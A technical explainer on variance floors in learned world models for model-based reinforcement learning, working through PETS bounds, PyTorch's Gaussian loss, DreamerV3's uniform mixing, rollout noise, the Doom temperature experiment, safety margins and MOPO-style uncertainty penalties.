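*It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) uses this form for quantities that must stay within an interval. The slope is largest halfway between the limits, at (b − a)/4, and shrinks towards zero at both ends. For quantities that only have to be positive, the paper uses softplus rather than the exponential function, because the exponential can make training unstable.

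### The smooth bounds in PETS

Chua and colleagues bound the logarithm of the variance. If ℓ is the network's raw output, PETS applies a ceiling and then a floor:

ℓ₁ = ℓmax − softplus(ℓmax − ℓ)

ℓ₂ = ℓmin + softplus(ℓ₁ − ℓmin)

σ² = exp(ℓ₂)

Between the limits, both lines leave the output almost unchanged. Near a limit, they bend it smoothly. With s(x) for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the slope is

∂ℓ₂/∂ℓ = s(ℓmax − ℓ) × s(ℓ₁ − ℓmin)

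With limits of −10 and 0.5, the first line changes a raw output of −20 by about a billionth. In the second line, softplus(−10) is 0.000045, so the result is −9.99995. The standard deviation is then exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067, about 150 times the 0.000045 that the raw output would have given. The slope is also about 0.000045, so only 1/22,000 of the gradient reaches the raw output.

| Raw output | Bounded log-variance | Standard deviation | Share of the gradient that reaches the raw output |
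|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10.00 | 0.0067 | 0.005% |
| −12 | −9.87 | 0.0072 | 12% |
| −10 | −9.31 | 0.0095 | 50% |
| −5 | −5.00 | 0.082 | 99% |
| 0 | −0.47 | 0.79 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.28 | 1% |

A raw output just below the floor can still recover, unlike one under a hard limit. At −20 the two differ little in practice.

The bounds distort the output more when the limits are close together. *Prior Learning in Introspective VAEs* (2024), which applies such limits to the hidden variables of a generative model, gives a one-line version:

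ℓ − softplus(ℓ − b) + softplus(a − ℓ)

where a is the floor and b the ceiling. Raw outputs at a and b end up somewhat inside the interval. If the limits are 10.5 apart, the bounded values keep about 87% of that distance, but if they are 1 apart, they keep only 24%. The remedy in the 2024 work is to make the bends sharper as the limits get closer, which preserves at least 85% of the distance at any spacing.

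### What happens when training can move the floor

Chua and colleagues added a small penalty to the loss that pulls PETS's two trained variance limits together, so that they would match the lowest and highest variances the model predicts on its training data. They report that the limits helped significantly, but give no separate results for them.

The gradient that doesn't reach the raw output goes to the limit instead:

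∂ℓ₂/∂ℓmin = 1 − s(ℓ₁ − ℓmin)

In the worked case this is 99.995%. If the network has memorised its training outcomes, the Gaussian loss pushes the log-variance down with a gradient of about ½, and nearly all of that gradient now acts on the floor. A small penalty is too weak to counteract this, so a learned floor can fall along with the variances it is supposed to limit and does not reliably prevent variance overfitting.

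The floor keeps the predicted variance from falling much below its training minimum in states outside the training data. But the model's errors are usually larger in those states, so a variance at that minimum may still be far too small.

Training cannot lower a fixed floor. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same two softplus lines with fixed limits of −10 and 4, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.0067 and 7.4. It mentions adjusting these limits during training only as a possibility.

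### A floor in the loss but not in the predictions

PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, includes a ready-made Gaussian loss with a lower limit on the variance. The formula for PyTorch's *GaussianNLLLoss* is

L = ½ [ log max(v, ε) + r² / max(v, ε) ]

where r is the residual and ε is 0.000001 by default. This looks like a hard limit, but PyTorch ignores the limit when it passes gradients back to the network. For a raw variance below ε, the gradient is

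∂L/∂v = (ε − r²) / (2ε²)

so a large residual can still raise the variance, which a true hard limit would prevent. A residual close to zero has the opposite effect. It keeps pushing the raw variance down, even though the loss itself has stopped improving.

The limit also applies only inside the loss, so a planner that samples using the raw variance has no floor. Suppose the raw variance for a position falls to 10⁻¹⁰ m². The loss uses 10⁻⁶ m² instead, a standard deviation of 1 mm, but the planner draws imagined positions with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. Engineers can avoid this by applying the limit to the network's output, so that the loss and the planner use the same value.

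### Numerical guards and floors for model error

PyTorch's limit, the constant that Abbas and colleagues add, and the minimum in garage are all there for numerical stability. A computer can't divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero, and very small variances produce enormous gradients. A tiny limit is enough to prevent these problems.

A floor meant to represent model error has to be much higher, because it should be comparable to the model's errors. A guard of 1 mm has no effect when the car's model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m instead of the correct 0.3 m. The predicted standard deviation would have to fall to 1 mm before the guard applied, and it would then be 300 times too small.

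Whether a program contains a minimum variance therefore says little about whether its predictions are overconfident. The value matters, and so do the units.

### Units and normalisation

A floor of 0.01 on the variance of a position keeps the standard deviation at or above 0.1 m if the position is in metres, but only 0.1 cm if it is in centimetres. A world model's state usually includes positions, angles and speeds, so the same floor can constrain one quantity tightly and barely affect another.

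*Mind the Uncertainty* normalises the inputs to its network but not the outputs, which are changes in the state. A lower limit of −10 on the log variance therefore means a standard deviation of 0.0067 in each output's own units. That would be 6.7 mm for a position in metres and about 0.4 degrees for an angle in radians.

Other programs also normalise the outputs, dividing each quantity by its standard deviation in the training data. If that scale is c and the floor on the normalised standard deviation is f, the floor in real units is

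σ ≥ c × f

Suppose one network predicts the position of the vehicle ahead on a map, and these positions have a standard deviation of 50 m in the recordings. Another network predicts how far the vehicle moves in the next tenth of a second, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The same setting of 0.0067 gives the first network a floor of 34 cm and the second a floor of 3.4 mm. If engineers recompute the scale as new recordings arrive, the floor in metres changes too, even though nobody has edited the setting.

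HTK sets the floor as a fraction of each quantity's variance, which makes it independent of the units. But the floor still depends on how much a quantity varies in the data, which may have little to do with how badly the model predicts it.

### Correlated errors

PETS predicts a separate variance for each component of the state, so a floor on each variance is enough. Some models predict a full covariance matrix, which also describes how the errors of different components vary together. In these models, the predicted variance of some combination of components can be close to zero even with a floor on each component's variance.

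Suppose that the car predicts the position of the vehicle ahead along an east–west axis and a north–south axis. Each has a variance of 0.09 m², exactly at the floor, and the correlation between the errors is 0.999. The matrix is

Σ = 0.09 × [ 1, 0.999 ; 0.999, 1 ]

Its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the longest and shortest axes of the error ellipse, are

0.09 × (1 + 0.999) ≈ 0.18 and 0.09 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.00009

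The standard deviation along the shortest axis is about 1 cm. If the vehicle is driving north-east, this is the model's uncertainty about the vehicle's sideways position, even though both variances pass the check. As the correlation approaches one, this standard deviation approaches zero.

The limit therefore has to apply to the eigenvalues. The program decomposes the matrix, raises any eigenvalue below the floor to the floor value, and puts the matrix back together. In this case the smaller eigenvalue rises to 0.09, the standard deviation along each map axis becomes 0.37 m, and the correlation falls to 0.33. Adding the floor to every diagonal entry instead takes less computation because it needs no decomposition. However, this raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so it also increases the variance in directions where it was already large enough.

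If the components have different units, an eigenvalue can mix metres with metres per second. Speech engineers avoid this by using a matrix F as the floor, often a tenth or a fifth of the average covariance in the model. They rescale the space so that F becomes the identity matrix, with a variance of 1 in every direction. They then raise every eigenvalue below 1 to 1 and reverse the rescaling. After that, no combination of components can have a smaller variance than F gives it.

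### A floor for discrete codes

In DreamerV3, which predicts discrete codes, Hafner and colleagues mix the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution. For K possible classes, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = 0.99 × (network's probability for i) + 0.01 / K

With 32 classes, every probability stays between 0.01/32 ≈ 0.0003 and about 0.9903, so the model can never be completely certain of one class.

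Hafner and colleagues added the mixture because their training loss occasionally spiked. The loss compares two distributions over the next code, one from an encoder that has seen the next observation and one from the predictor, which hasn't. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distributions match and can grow without limit as they differ more. If the encoder is certain of a class to which the predictor gives a probability of one in a billion, the divergence is 20.7 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) With the mixture in both distributions and 32 classes, the divergence can't exceed about 8 nats for one code.

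The cap has the same side effect as a limit on a Gaussian's variance. A network that gives the correct class almost no probability would normally get the strongest possible correction, but the mixture makes that correction weak because most of the stated probability comes from the fixed uniform part. If the network's own probability for the correct class is one in a million, the gradient on that class's raw score is only about 0.3% of what it would be without the mixture.

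A Gaussian widened by a variance floor still gives more probability to outcomes near the mean than to distant ones, so most of the outcomes the floor adds resemble the prediction. Mixing in a uniform distribution instead adds the same probability to every class, including classes that represent very different scenes.

DreamerV3's world model is still in use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the common basis for comparing 24 ways of rewarding a system for exploring.

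### Settings that resemble a predictive floor

DreamerV3 also has a minimum on its loss, known as free bits:

loss = max(1 nat, KL divergence)

When the divergence is below 1 nat, this loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so training concentrates on its other goals. Hafner and colleagues use this to stop the model from making its codes easy to predict by leaving out information about the observations. The minimum does not limit certainty, because if the encoder and the predictor both give 99% to the same class, the divergence is zero and the loss does not penalize either distribution. Free bits may still leave some predictions wider than they would be without it. If the divergence depends on a single code and the encoder is certain of it, training stops raising the predictor's probability for that code at about 37%, because −log 0.37 ≈ 1.

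A sampling temperature changes how widely a trained model samples. For a Gaussian, a temperature T multiplies the variance by T, so it can't widen a prediction whose variance is zero. A temperature of 4 doubles the standard deviation, turning 1 mm into 2 mm and 1 m into 2 m. A floor of 0.3 m on the standard deviation would instead raise 1 mm to 0.3 m and leave 1 m unchanged.

Planners often have a spread of their own, over the actions they consider. PETS plans with the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate action sequences from a distribution, keeps the best ones and moves the distribution towards them. A minimum spread here would keep the planner from settling on one plan too early, but it wouldn't describe how uncertain the results of those actions are. In one experiment, Chua and colleagues ran this search with the simulator itself in place of the learned model. The predictions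 were exact, but the search still needed varied actions, and it sampled 500 candidates in each of five rounds.

Policies that choose actions at random have similar limits. The *Gaussian model* in skrl, another reinforcement learning library, by default keeps the logarithm of the actions' standard deviation between −20 and 2. The lower limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about two billionths, so it is a numerical safeguard for the actions and does not set a variance floor for any prediction.

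The term "variance floor" can also refer to learned representations, the internal numbers with which a network describes its inputs. A network can sometimes reduce its training loss by giving every input the same description. VICReg, a method for learning representations without labels, counters this with a penalty on each number whose standard deviation across inputs falls below a target γ:

penalty = max(0, γ − standard deviation across inputs)

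Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, uses a related floor in a language model. Oskin wanted internal units with values v between 0 and 1 to act as clear detectors, close to 0 or 1 for each input, and therefore penalised v(1 − v). If μ is a unit's average value, the average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − Var(v)

A useful detector that is 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A dead unit that is always 0 also has zero penalty, and training tended to produce dead units. A floor on each unit's variance across inputs penalized dead units, and the model regained its clear detectors and its quality.

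This variance measures how much embeddings differ from one input to another, while predictive variance measures how uncertain the model is about what follows a single input. A joint-embedding world model can have embeddings that vary widely across scenes and still predict the next embedding as one exact point.

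## What does a floor do to imagined futures?

A variance floor applies to one prediction at a time, but a planner usually predicts many steps ahead. In a sampled rollout, each prediction starts from a state drawn from the previous prediction, so the noise from the floor accumulates. How much accumulates depends on the rollout's length and whether the environment amplifies small differences.

### How noise and bias accumulate

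Suppose that the car's model predicts the position of the vehicle ahead with almost no variance, and that an engineer sets a floor of 0.3 m on the standard deviation. Let e be the distance between a sampled rollout and the same rollout without noise. If each step multiplies the existing distance by a factor a, then

next e = a × e + 0.3ε

where ε is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Independent variances add, so the standard deviation after n steps is

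0.3 × √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … ), with n terms under the root

If a is 1, this is 0.3√n, or 1.5 m after 25 steps. The situation is unstable if a is above 1, as when a walking robot has started to tip over, and corrects itself if a is below 1, as when a driver steers back towards the middle of the lane.

The model's own errors may not be independent from step to step. If the model places the vehicle 0.3 m too far forward at every step, the errors all point the same way and add up directly:

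0.3 × (1 + a + a² + … ), again with n terms

| Factor a | Spread from a 0.3 m floor after 25 steps | Error from a 0.3 m bias after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 m | 2.8 m |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 1.1 | 7.1 m | 29.5 m |

The noise and the bias are the same size at the first step, but by step 25 the error from the bias is four to five times as large as the spread of the imagined futures. With a factor of 1, the spread grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the error from the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. At step 25, the vehicle's true position is therefore five standard deviations from the centre of the imagined futures, and the model assigns a probability of less than one in a million to an error at least that large.

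Raising the floor does not solve this, because a spread of 7.5 m after 25 steps requires a floor of 1.5 m, which is five times too wide for the first step. Singh's correction factors for the walking robot also had to grow with the horizon.

Simulating a persistent error requires noise that also persists. If the car's software draws one error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m at the start of each rollout and repeats it at every step, the imagined futures spread by 7.5 m after 25 steps. PETS can do something similar by keeping each particle with the same network from its ensemble throughout a rollout. Its other sampling method assigns each particle to a new random network at every step. Keeping the same network makes sense because the true dynamics do not change during a rollout, so a network that is wrong about them stays wrong. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, however, how uncertainty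 passed from step to step mattered little compared with the type of model.

### Rollouts that ignore the variance

A floor on the variance has no direct effect on a rollout that uses only the mean. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, trained an ensemble of Gaussian networks for simulated robots that had to stay within safety limits. At each step of a rollout, their system picks one network at random and moves to its predicted mean without sampling. They found this more stable than sampling when the real outcomes were not normally distributed.

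The variance still matters in that system because it affects how far ahead the system imagines. The system measures the average KL divergence between the networks' predictions, and it shortens rollouts and mixes in more real data to limit this disagreement. For two Gaussians with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, the divergence is

d² / (2σ²)

If two networks' predictions differ by 0.1 m and both have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the divergence is 0.5. A floor of 0.3 m would reduce it to 0.06, although the predictions still differ by 0.1 m. The system would then use its imagined futures for longer, probably the opposite of what an engineer adding a floor would want.

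### Rare outcomes in a batch of samples

With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the car's model would practically never produce a sample more than 1 m from its prediction. With a floor of 0.3 m, about 58% of batches of 1,000 samples contain at least one. A planner that samples from the model can account for these errors.

Discrete floors, such as DreamerV3's 1% uniform share, work differently. In DreamerV3's predecessor, DreamerV2, each state has 32 codes with 32 classes each, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). The DreamerV3 settings in *Mind Dreamer* (2026) keep both numbers and imagine 15 steps ahead. One rollout therefore makes 32 × 15 = 480 draws, and the chance that at least one comes from the uniform part is

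1 − 0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 99%

A rollout contains nearly five such draws on average. Almost every imagined future includes a few codes that the model picked at random, and the later steps continue from them.

Any particular outcome is still rare. If the network itself gives a class no probability, the floor gives it 0.01/32 ≈ 0.0003. The chance that it appears at a given step in a batch of 1,000 samples is

1 − (1 − 0.01/32)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 27%

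and a planner would need about 9,600 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

These figures are for a change in a single code. The model draws each code separately, so an event that requires two unlikely classes at the same step has a probability of about one in 10 million, and one that requires three has a probability of about one in 33 billion. A pedestrian stepping into the road may well change several codes at once. The floor would then add many isolated unlikely codes to the rollouts, but a pedestrian stepping into the road would remain almost as rare as before.

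Searching for dangerous futures can be more efficient than waiting for them to appear at random. *StressDream* (2026) does this with a video world model, which turns random noise into a video of what might happen. The method adjusts the noise until the video shows a bad outcome for the robot. In every task tested, a robot policy fine-tuned on these pessimistic videos succeeded more often than one fine-tuned on ordinary generated videos. However, large adjustments can make the videos implausible, and no adjustment can produce an outcome missing from the model's distribution. A discrete floor makes such outcomes possible in principle, but only by allowing every combination of codes, including many that match no real scene.

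### The temperature experiment

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports the classic test of extra randomness in a learned simulator. The test uses a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay still. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

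Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next value of each number as a mixture of five Gaussians. A mixture suits this game because a monster either shoots or doesn't, and different components can represent the two cases. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game.

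While the controller trained, they varied the model's temperature, τ. In the usual definition for mixtures, temperature multiplies the variance of each Gaussian by τ. It also raises each component's weight to the power 1/τ, after which the program rescales the weights to add up to one. The second and third columns below show the effect on the standard deviations and on a component whose weight is 5% at τ = 1. The last two columns show the measured scores.

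| Temperature | Standard deviation, relative to the trained model | Weight of a 5% component | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | practically 0 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.3% | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 1.07 | 7.2% | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 1.14 | 9.4% | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | – | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the model never shot a fireball, whatever the controller did. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model could no longer switch to the component in which fireballs form. The controller survived to the end of almost every imagined game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one.

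The controller could also exploit flaws in a model that did produce fireballs. In early experiments, it learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. The controller received the recurrent network's internal state as an input, which made these flaws easier to find. More randomness made them harder to exploit, because a trick that depended on one exact sequence of predictions no longer worked reliably.

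The best real score came at a temperature of 1.15, where the imagined game was harder than the real one. It was 224 steps higher than the score at a temperature of 1. With 100 test games at each setting, the standard error of that difference is about 75 steps, so luck in the test games probably doesn't explain it. Luck in training the controllers could still have contributed. At 1.3 the average score fell, but scores varied much less between games, with a standard deviation of 139 compared with 556 at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as a less risky strategy.

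Temperature only rescales the model's existing spread, so it is not strictly a floor. In a mixture, it also cannot restore a component whose weight is zero.

A variance floor would not have brought back the fireballs at a temperature of 0.1 either. They disappeared because the mixture component that produced them had lost its weight, and a floor only widens components that are still sampled. A lower limit on the weights, similar to DreamerV3's uniform share, would have come closer to fixing this. Even at the best temperature, the standard deviations were only 7% larger than in the trained model. The experiment therefore supports training a controller in a more random model, but is weak evidence for a variance floor.

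The model's handling of death stayed overconfident at every temperature. In a longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an imagined game ended only when the predicted probability of death exceeded 50%, which they found more stable than drawing deaths at random. Under this rule, a 40% chance of death at some step had no effect, so a 1% floor on that probability would have changed nothing.

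### Later tests of added noise

Wellmer and Kwok (2021) used the same *Doom* scenario in *Dropout's Dream Land*. Controllers trained in their ordinary world model scored 849, close to Ha and Schmidhuber's 868 at a temperature of 1, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce the temperature results. The optimum at 1.15 should therefore not guide other systems.

They also ran a test that is closer to a variance floor, using a racing game in which a car has to cover as much of a track as possible. They trained controllers inside learned models and added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the predicted state at every step. For comparison, they tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so gives a slightly different model each time.

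| Model in which the controller trained | Score in the real game |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 399 |
| Ordinary model, with noise of variance 0.01 | 455 |
| Ordinary model, with noise of variance 1 | 147 |
| Dropout during the model's training only | −36 |
| Dropout also in rollouts, averaged over 10 versions | −56 |
| Dropout also in rollouts, new version at each step | 625 |
| Random play | −50 |

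Adding a little noise improved the score by 14%, but adding a lot cut it by more than half. The larger noise had roughly the same variance as the compressed states, so it would have hidden most of the differences between moments.

The dropout results are stronger evidence that variety in rollouts can help. The model trained with dropout predicted less accurately than the ordinary one, and controllers trained in it without further randomness did no better than random play. Switching off different parts of the network at each step raised the score to 625. Averaging the predictions of 10 versions removed the benefit, because the controller then faced a single average model whose flaws it could exploit. Dropout may have helped so much more than Gaussian noise because it changes the predictions in ways that depend on what the network has learned, whereas the noise shifts every number independently.

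Wellmer and Kwok found no advantage in keeping one error for the whole rollout, though by the earlier arithmetic this should prepare a controller better than fresh errors at each step. In the *Doom* scenario, controllers scored 933 when the dropout pattern changed at every step and 786 when it changed only between games. In the racing game, the scores were 625 and 601, a difference within the range of chance. Their explanation is that changing the pattern at every step exposes the controller to over 1,000 times as many versions of the model.

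The result reversed when two separately trained models replaced dropout. Controllers scored 398 in the racing game when each imagined race used one model throughout, but −78 when the model could change at every step. Each network encoded the past in its own way, so neither could use the other's internal state. How often to redraw an error therefore depends on how real errors persist and on how the redraw affects the model.

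### When sampling noise makes things worse

If a model is already right, adding noise to it only does harm. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) gave a planner the exact simulator for a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. As they added more noise to the simulator's transitions, the rollouts became less accurate and the planner's reward fell. The task is deterministic, so any floor above zero would overstate its uncertainty.

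Noise can also spoil a policy's training data. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) examines rollouts that draw a random network from an ensemble at every step, as one version of PETS does. The imagined states then vary because of both the randomness that each network predicts and the disagreement between networks. Suppose that the predicted randomness has a variance of 0.04 m² and the disagreement adds 0.05 m². Each step then has a standard deviation of 0.3 m instead of the environment's 0.2 m, and after 25 steps the spread is 1.5 m instead of 1.0 m. The policy therefore trains on states that the real system would rarely reach.

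Infoprop estimates how much of the spread comes from disagreement and removes that part from the imagined states. It also tracks the total information lost to model error and stops the rollout when that total gets too high. On a simulated one-legged robot, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, while two earlier methods stopped after about 10. Policies trained this way matched or outperformed the earlier methods on several standard tasks, but training was unstable on a simulated humanoid.

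Infoprop removes noise and a floor adds it, but this does not necessarily count against a floor. Infoprop assumes that the model has negligible bias and does not understate the environment's randomness. Frauenknecht and colleagues checked that these assumptions were reasonable for their models. An overconfident model may violate both, and removing its noise would then make its rollouts even narrower.

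A third problem arises when a planner compares noisy rollouts. Suppose a planner considers 100 equally good plans and simulates each one once, with the 1.5 m of noise that a 0.3 m floor produces over 25 steps. If the score is the final position, the top-scoring plan will look about 3.8 m better than it is. Averaging 20 rollouts per plan, as PETS does with its 20 particles, reduces this to about 0.8 m. More rollouts cannot correct a floor that is too high, because they only give a more precise average over a distribution that is too wide.

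In *Fewer Steps, Better Plans*, Chen, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in robot navigation. Their planner considers 120 short paths, generates one imagined future for each, and averages the three whose final views look most like the goal. The world model turns random noise into a prediction in 49 refinement steps. Using fewer steps makes the images less realistic but also less dependent on the initial noise.

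To measure how much luck had contributed to the chosen paths' scores, Chen and colleagues simulated the paths again with new noise. With 49 steps, the scores fell by 1.22 standard deviations of the true differences between paths. With two steps, they fell by only 0.39. Compared with a single 49-step rollout, averaging a pair of two-step rollouts reduced the planner's average position error from about 34 to 31 cm on outdoor recordings and from 71 to 66 cm in indoor crowds. Averaging three 49-step rollouts worked about as well indoors but took 37 times as many network evaluations.

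Chen and colleagues found that giving every path the same random noise, an approach that needs less computation, didn't help with 49-step rollouts. In the simple formula for e, identical noise would shift all the plans equally and cancel out of the comparison. They suggest that in the rollouts, the effects of the shared noise diverge as the different actions pass through hundreds of network evaluations.

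Removing nearly all the variance made some plans worse. With a single refinement step, the model produces almost exactly the average of the possible futures. On the quarter of indoor paths with the sharpest turns, the position error was 98 cm with one step and 94 cm with four. The difference is small, and the tests compared planned paths with two seconds of recorded movement, so they did not measure collisions. On a third dataset, recorded mostly on smooth pavements, a straight line did better than every planner that used a world model.

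## When does a floor change the chosen action?

A variance floor changes a planner's choice only if it affects some plans more than others. If it makes every plan look worse by the same amount, the planner still chooses the same plan.

### A case where noise changes nothing

Suppose the car is x metres from its ideal distance behind the vehicle ahead and can adjust that distance by u in the next step. The new error is x + u + w, where w is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The planner minimises the squared error plus the squared adjustment, because large adjustments are uncomfortable. The expected cost is

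E[(x + u + w)² + u²] = (x + u)² + u² + σ²

The adjustment u does not affect the last term, so the best choice is u = −x/2 whatever the variance. For an error of 1 m, a floor that raises the standard deviation from 0.1 m to 0.3 m raises the expected cost from 0.51 to 0.59, but the best adjustment is 0.5 m either way.

The same holds for plans of many steps if the system is linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise averages zero, and there are no limits on the states or actions. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) sets out these conditions. At every step, the expected future cost is then a quadratic function of the state plus a constant, and the noise affects only the constant. The planner can therefore act as if there were no noise, which engineers call certainty equivalence.

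The noise must also be the same for every action. Suppose the effect of an adjustment has a standard deviation of half the adjustment's size. The best response to a 1 m error is then 0.44 m rather than 0.5 m. A floor of 0.3 m gives every adjustment below 0.6 m the same variance, so the planner goes back to 0.5 m. That raises the real expected cost by only about 1%, but *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) points out that some systems become unstable if their controller ignores this kind of noise.

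### Cliffs, rare outcomes and risk aversion

In many real tasks, a small extra error turns success into failure. Suppose the car can drive through a narrow gap with 0.2 m to spare on each side, or take a slower route with 1 m to spare. The gap is worth 10 and the slower route is worth 8, but touching anything on either route reduces its value to 0.

| Standard deviation of the car's sideways position | Expected value of the narrow gap | Expected value of the slower route |
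|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 m | 5.0 | 8.0 |

A floor of 0.3 m changes the choice from the gap to the slower route. This is the right choice if the car's errors really have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, because the car would then touch something on about half of its trips through the gap but only about 1 in 1,200 trips by the slower route.

A floor can also change the choice by keeping the predicted probability of a rare, severe outcome above zero. DreamerV3's uniform share gives every class a probability of at least 1 in 3,200. If one class represents a collision that slowing down would prevent, a planner that minimises expected loss will slow down whenever the loss from a collision is more than 3,200 times the loss from slowing down. It will do this even on an empty road, because the minimum probability is the same everywhere. If a collision requires two such classes at once,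 the ratio of losses has to exceed about 10 million.

A risk-averse planner may respond to a floor even in the linear example. Suppose it minimises the expected cost plus the variance of the cost. For Gaussian noise, the variance of the squared error is

4(x + u)²σ² + 2σ⁴

The first term depends on the adjustment, so being close to the target matters more as noise increases. The best adjustment for a 1 m error rises from 0.51 m when the standard deviation is 0.1 m to 0.58 m when it is 0.3 m.

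### Safety margins

Some planners set a limit on the probability of a collision and then pick the best plan within that limit. If errors are Gaussian and only errors in one direction are dangerous, the planner has to keep a distance of

margin = z × σ

where z depends on the limit. For a limit of 0.1%, z is 3.09. The car that predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m therefore keeps a margin of 0.31 m. Its errors really have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, so the margin covers only 1.03 real standard deviations, and the risk is about 15%. With a floor of 0.3 m, the margin becomes 0.93 m and the risk is 0.1%, as intended.

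| Limit on collision risk | Margin at 0.1 m | Real risk with that margin | Margin with a 0.3 m floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 m | 29% | 0.49 m |
| 1% | 0.23 m | 22% | 0.70 m |
| 0.1% | 0.31 m | 15% | 0.93 m |
| 0.01% | 0.37 m | 11% | 1.12 m |

A stricter risk limit does little to compensate for an overconfident model. Tightening the limit from 5% to 0.01% cuts the intended risk 500-fold but the real risk by less than two-thirds. Without a variance floor, an engineer would have to set the limit at about 1 in 10²⁰ to bring the real risk down to 0.1%.

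With the 0.1% limit, the floor rules out plans that pass between 0.31 m and 0.93 m from an obstacle. If the best plan stays 2 m away, the floor doesn't change the chosen action. The floor corrects only the size of the spread, so 0.93 m is still too little if large errors are more common than a Gaussian predicts, as Singh found for the walking robot.

A planner can also account for uncertainty about which model is right. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) presents LAMBDA, which samples several plausible models and simulates a policy in each. It judges safety by the model that predicts the most harm, and reward by the model that predicts the most reward, which encourages exploration. LAMBDA met its safety limits on all six simulated navigation tasks tested. A variance floor would widen the range of futures each model predicts, but it would not make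 the models differ more from one another, so it can't replace comparing several models.

### What a floor does to an uncertainty penalty

Other methods subtract the predicted uncertainty from the reward. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) introduced the penalty λu that RWM-U later adapted. It trains a policy inside an ensemble of Gaussian models learned from fixed recordings. The weight λ works as in RWM-U, but u is the largest of the models' predicted standard deviations, each combined over all the state's components.

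Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised reward in the model is a lower bound on its real reward. An overconfident model breaks the first condition, and a sufficiently high floor could restore it.

The bound would then hold, but it might no longer affect which policy is chosen. Suppose the floor f is higher than every standard deviation the models predict. The penalty is then λf at every step, so every policy loses the same λfT over an episode of T steps. The policy with the highest penalised reward is also the one with the highest reward before the penalty, and it can exploit the model as much as it could without one.

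MOPO's experiments show how much this could matter. The table gives average rewards for four tasks with simulated robots. In the last two, the robot has to do something that the recordings don't show.

| Task | Penalty from predicted variance | Penalty from disagreement | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 |
| Cheetah, jumping | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
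| Ant, running in a new direction | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference to the running cheetah but was essential for the ant. Results for the jumping cheetah without a penalty varied greatly between runs, so −981 is only a rough figure.

A lower floor, which affects only some actions, can make the planner choose a more uncertain one. Suppose λ is 1 and the floor is 0.3:

| Action | Reward | Predicted standard deviation | Penalised reward, no floor | Penalised reward, with floor |
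|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C | 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The floor reverses the order of the actions. Action C, the most uncertain, becomes the best because its penalty stays the same while the others' penalties rise. This change is correct if all three actions really have errors of at least 0.3, because A then looked safer only because the model underestimated its error. If the model's error estimate for A was accurate, the floor has made the planner less cautious.

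Whether a floor affects the penalty depends on how engineers calculate the penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares six versions. MOPO's version uses the predicted variances, so a floor affects it directly. The MOReL method uses the largest difference between any two models' predicted means, which a floor leaves unchanged. Li and colleagues' penalty for RWM-U also uses the means. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), penalties of this type now typically use disagreement between models, so a floor would have no direct effect on many current systems.

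Lu and colleagues favour a version that combines the two:

u² = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

Suppose the predicted variances are close to zero and the models' means have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one state and 0.3 in another. The penalty is then three times as large in the second state. A floor of 0.3 on each model's standard deviation raises the penalties to 0.32 and 0.42, so the second is only a third larger.

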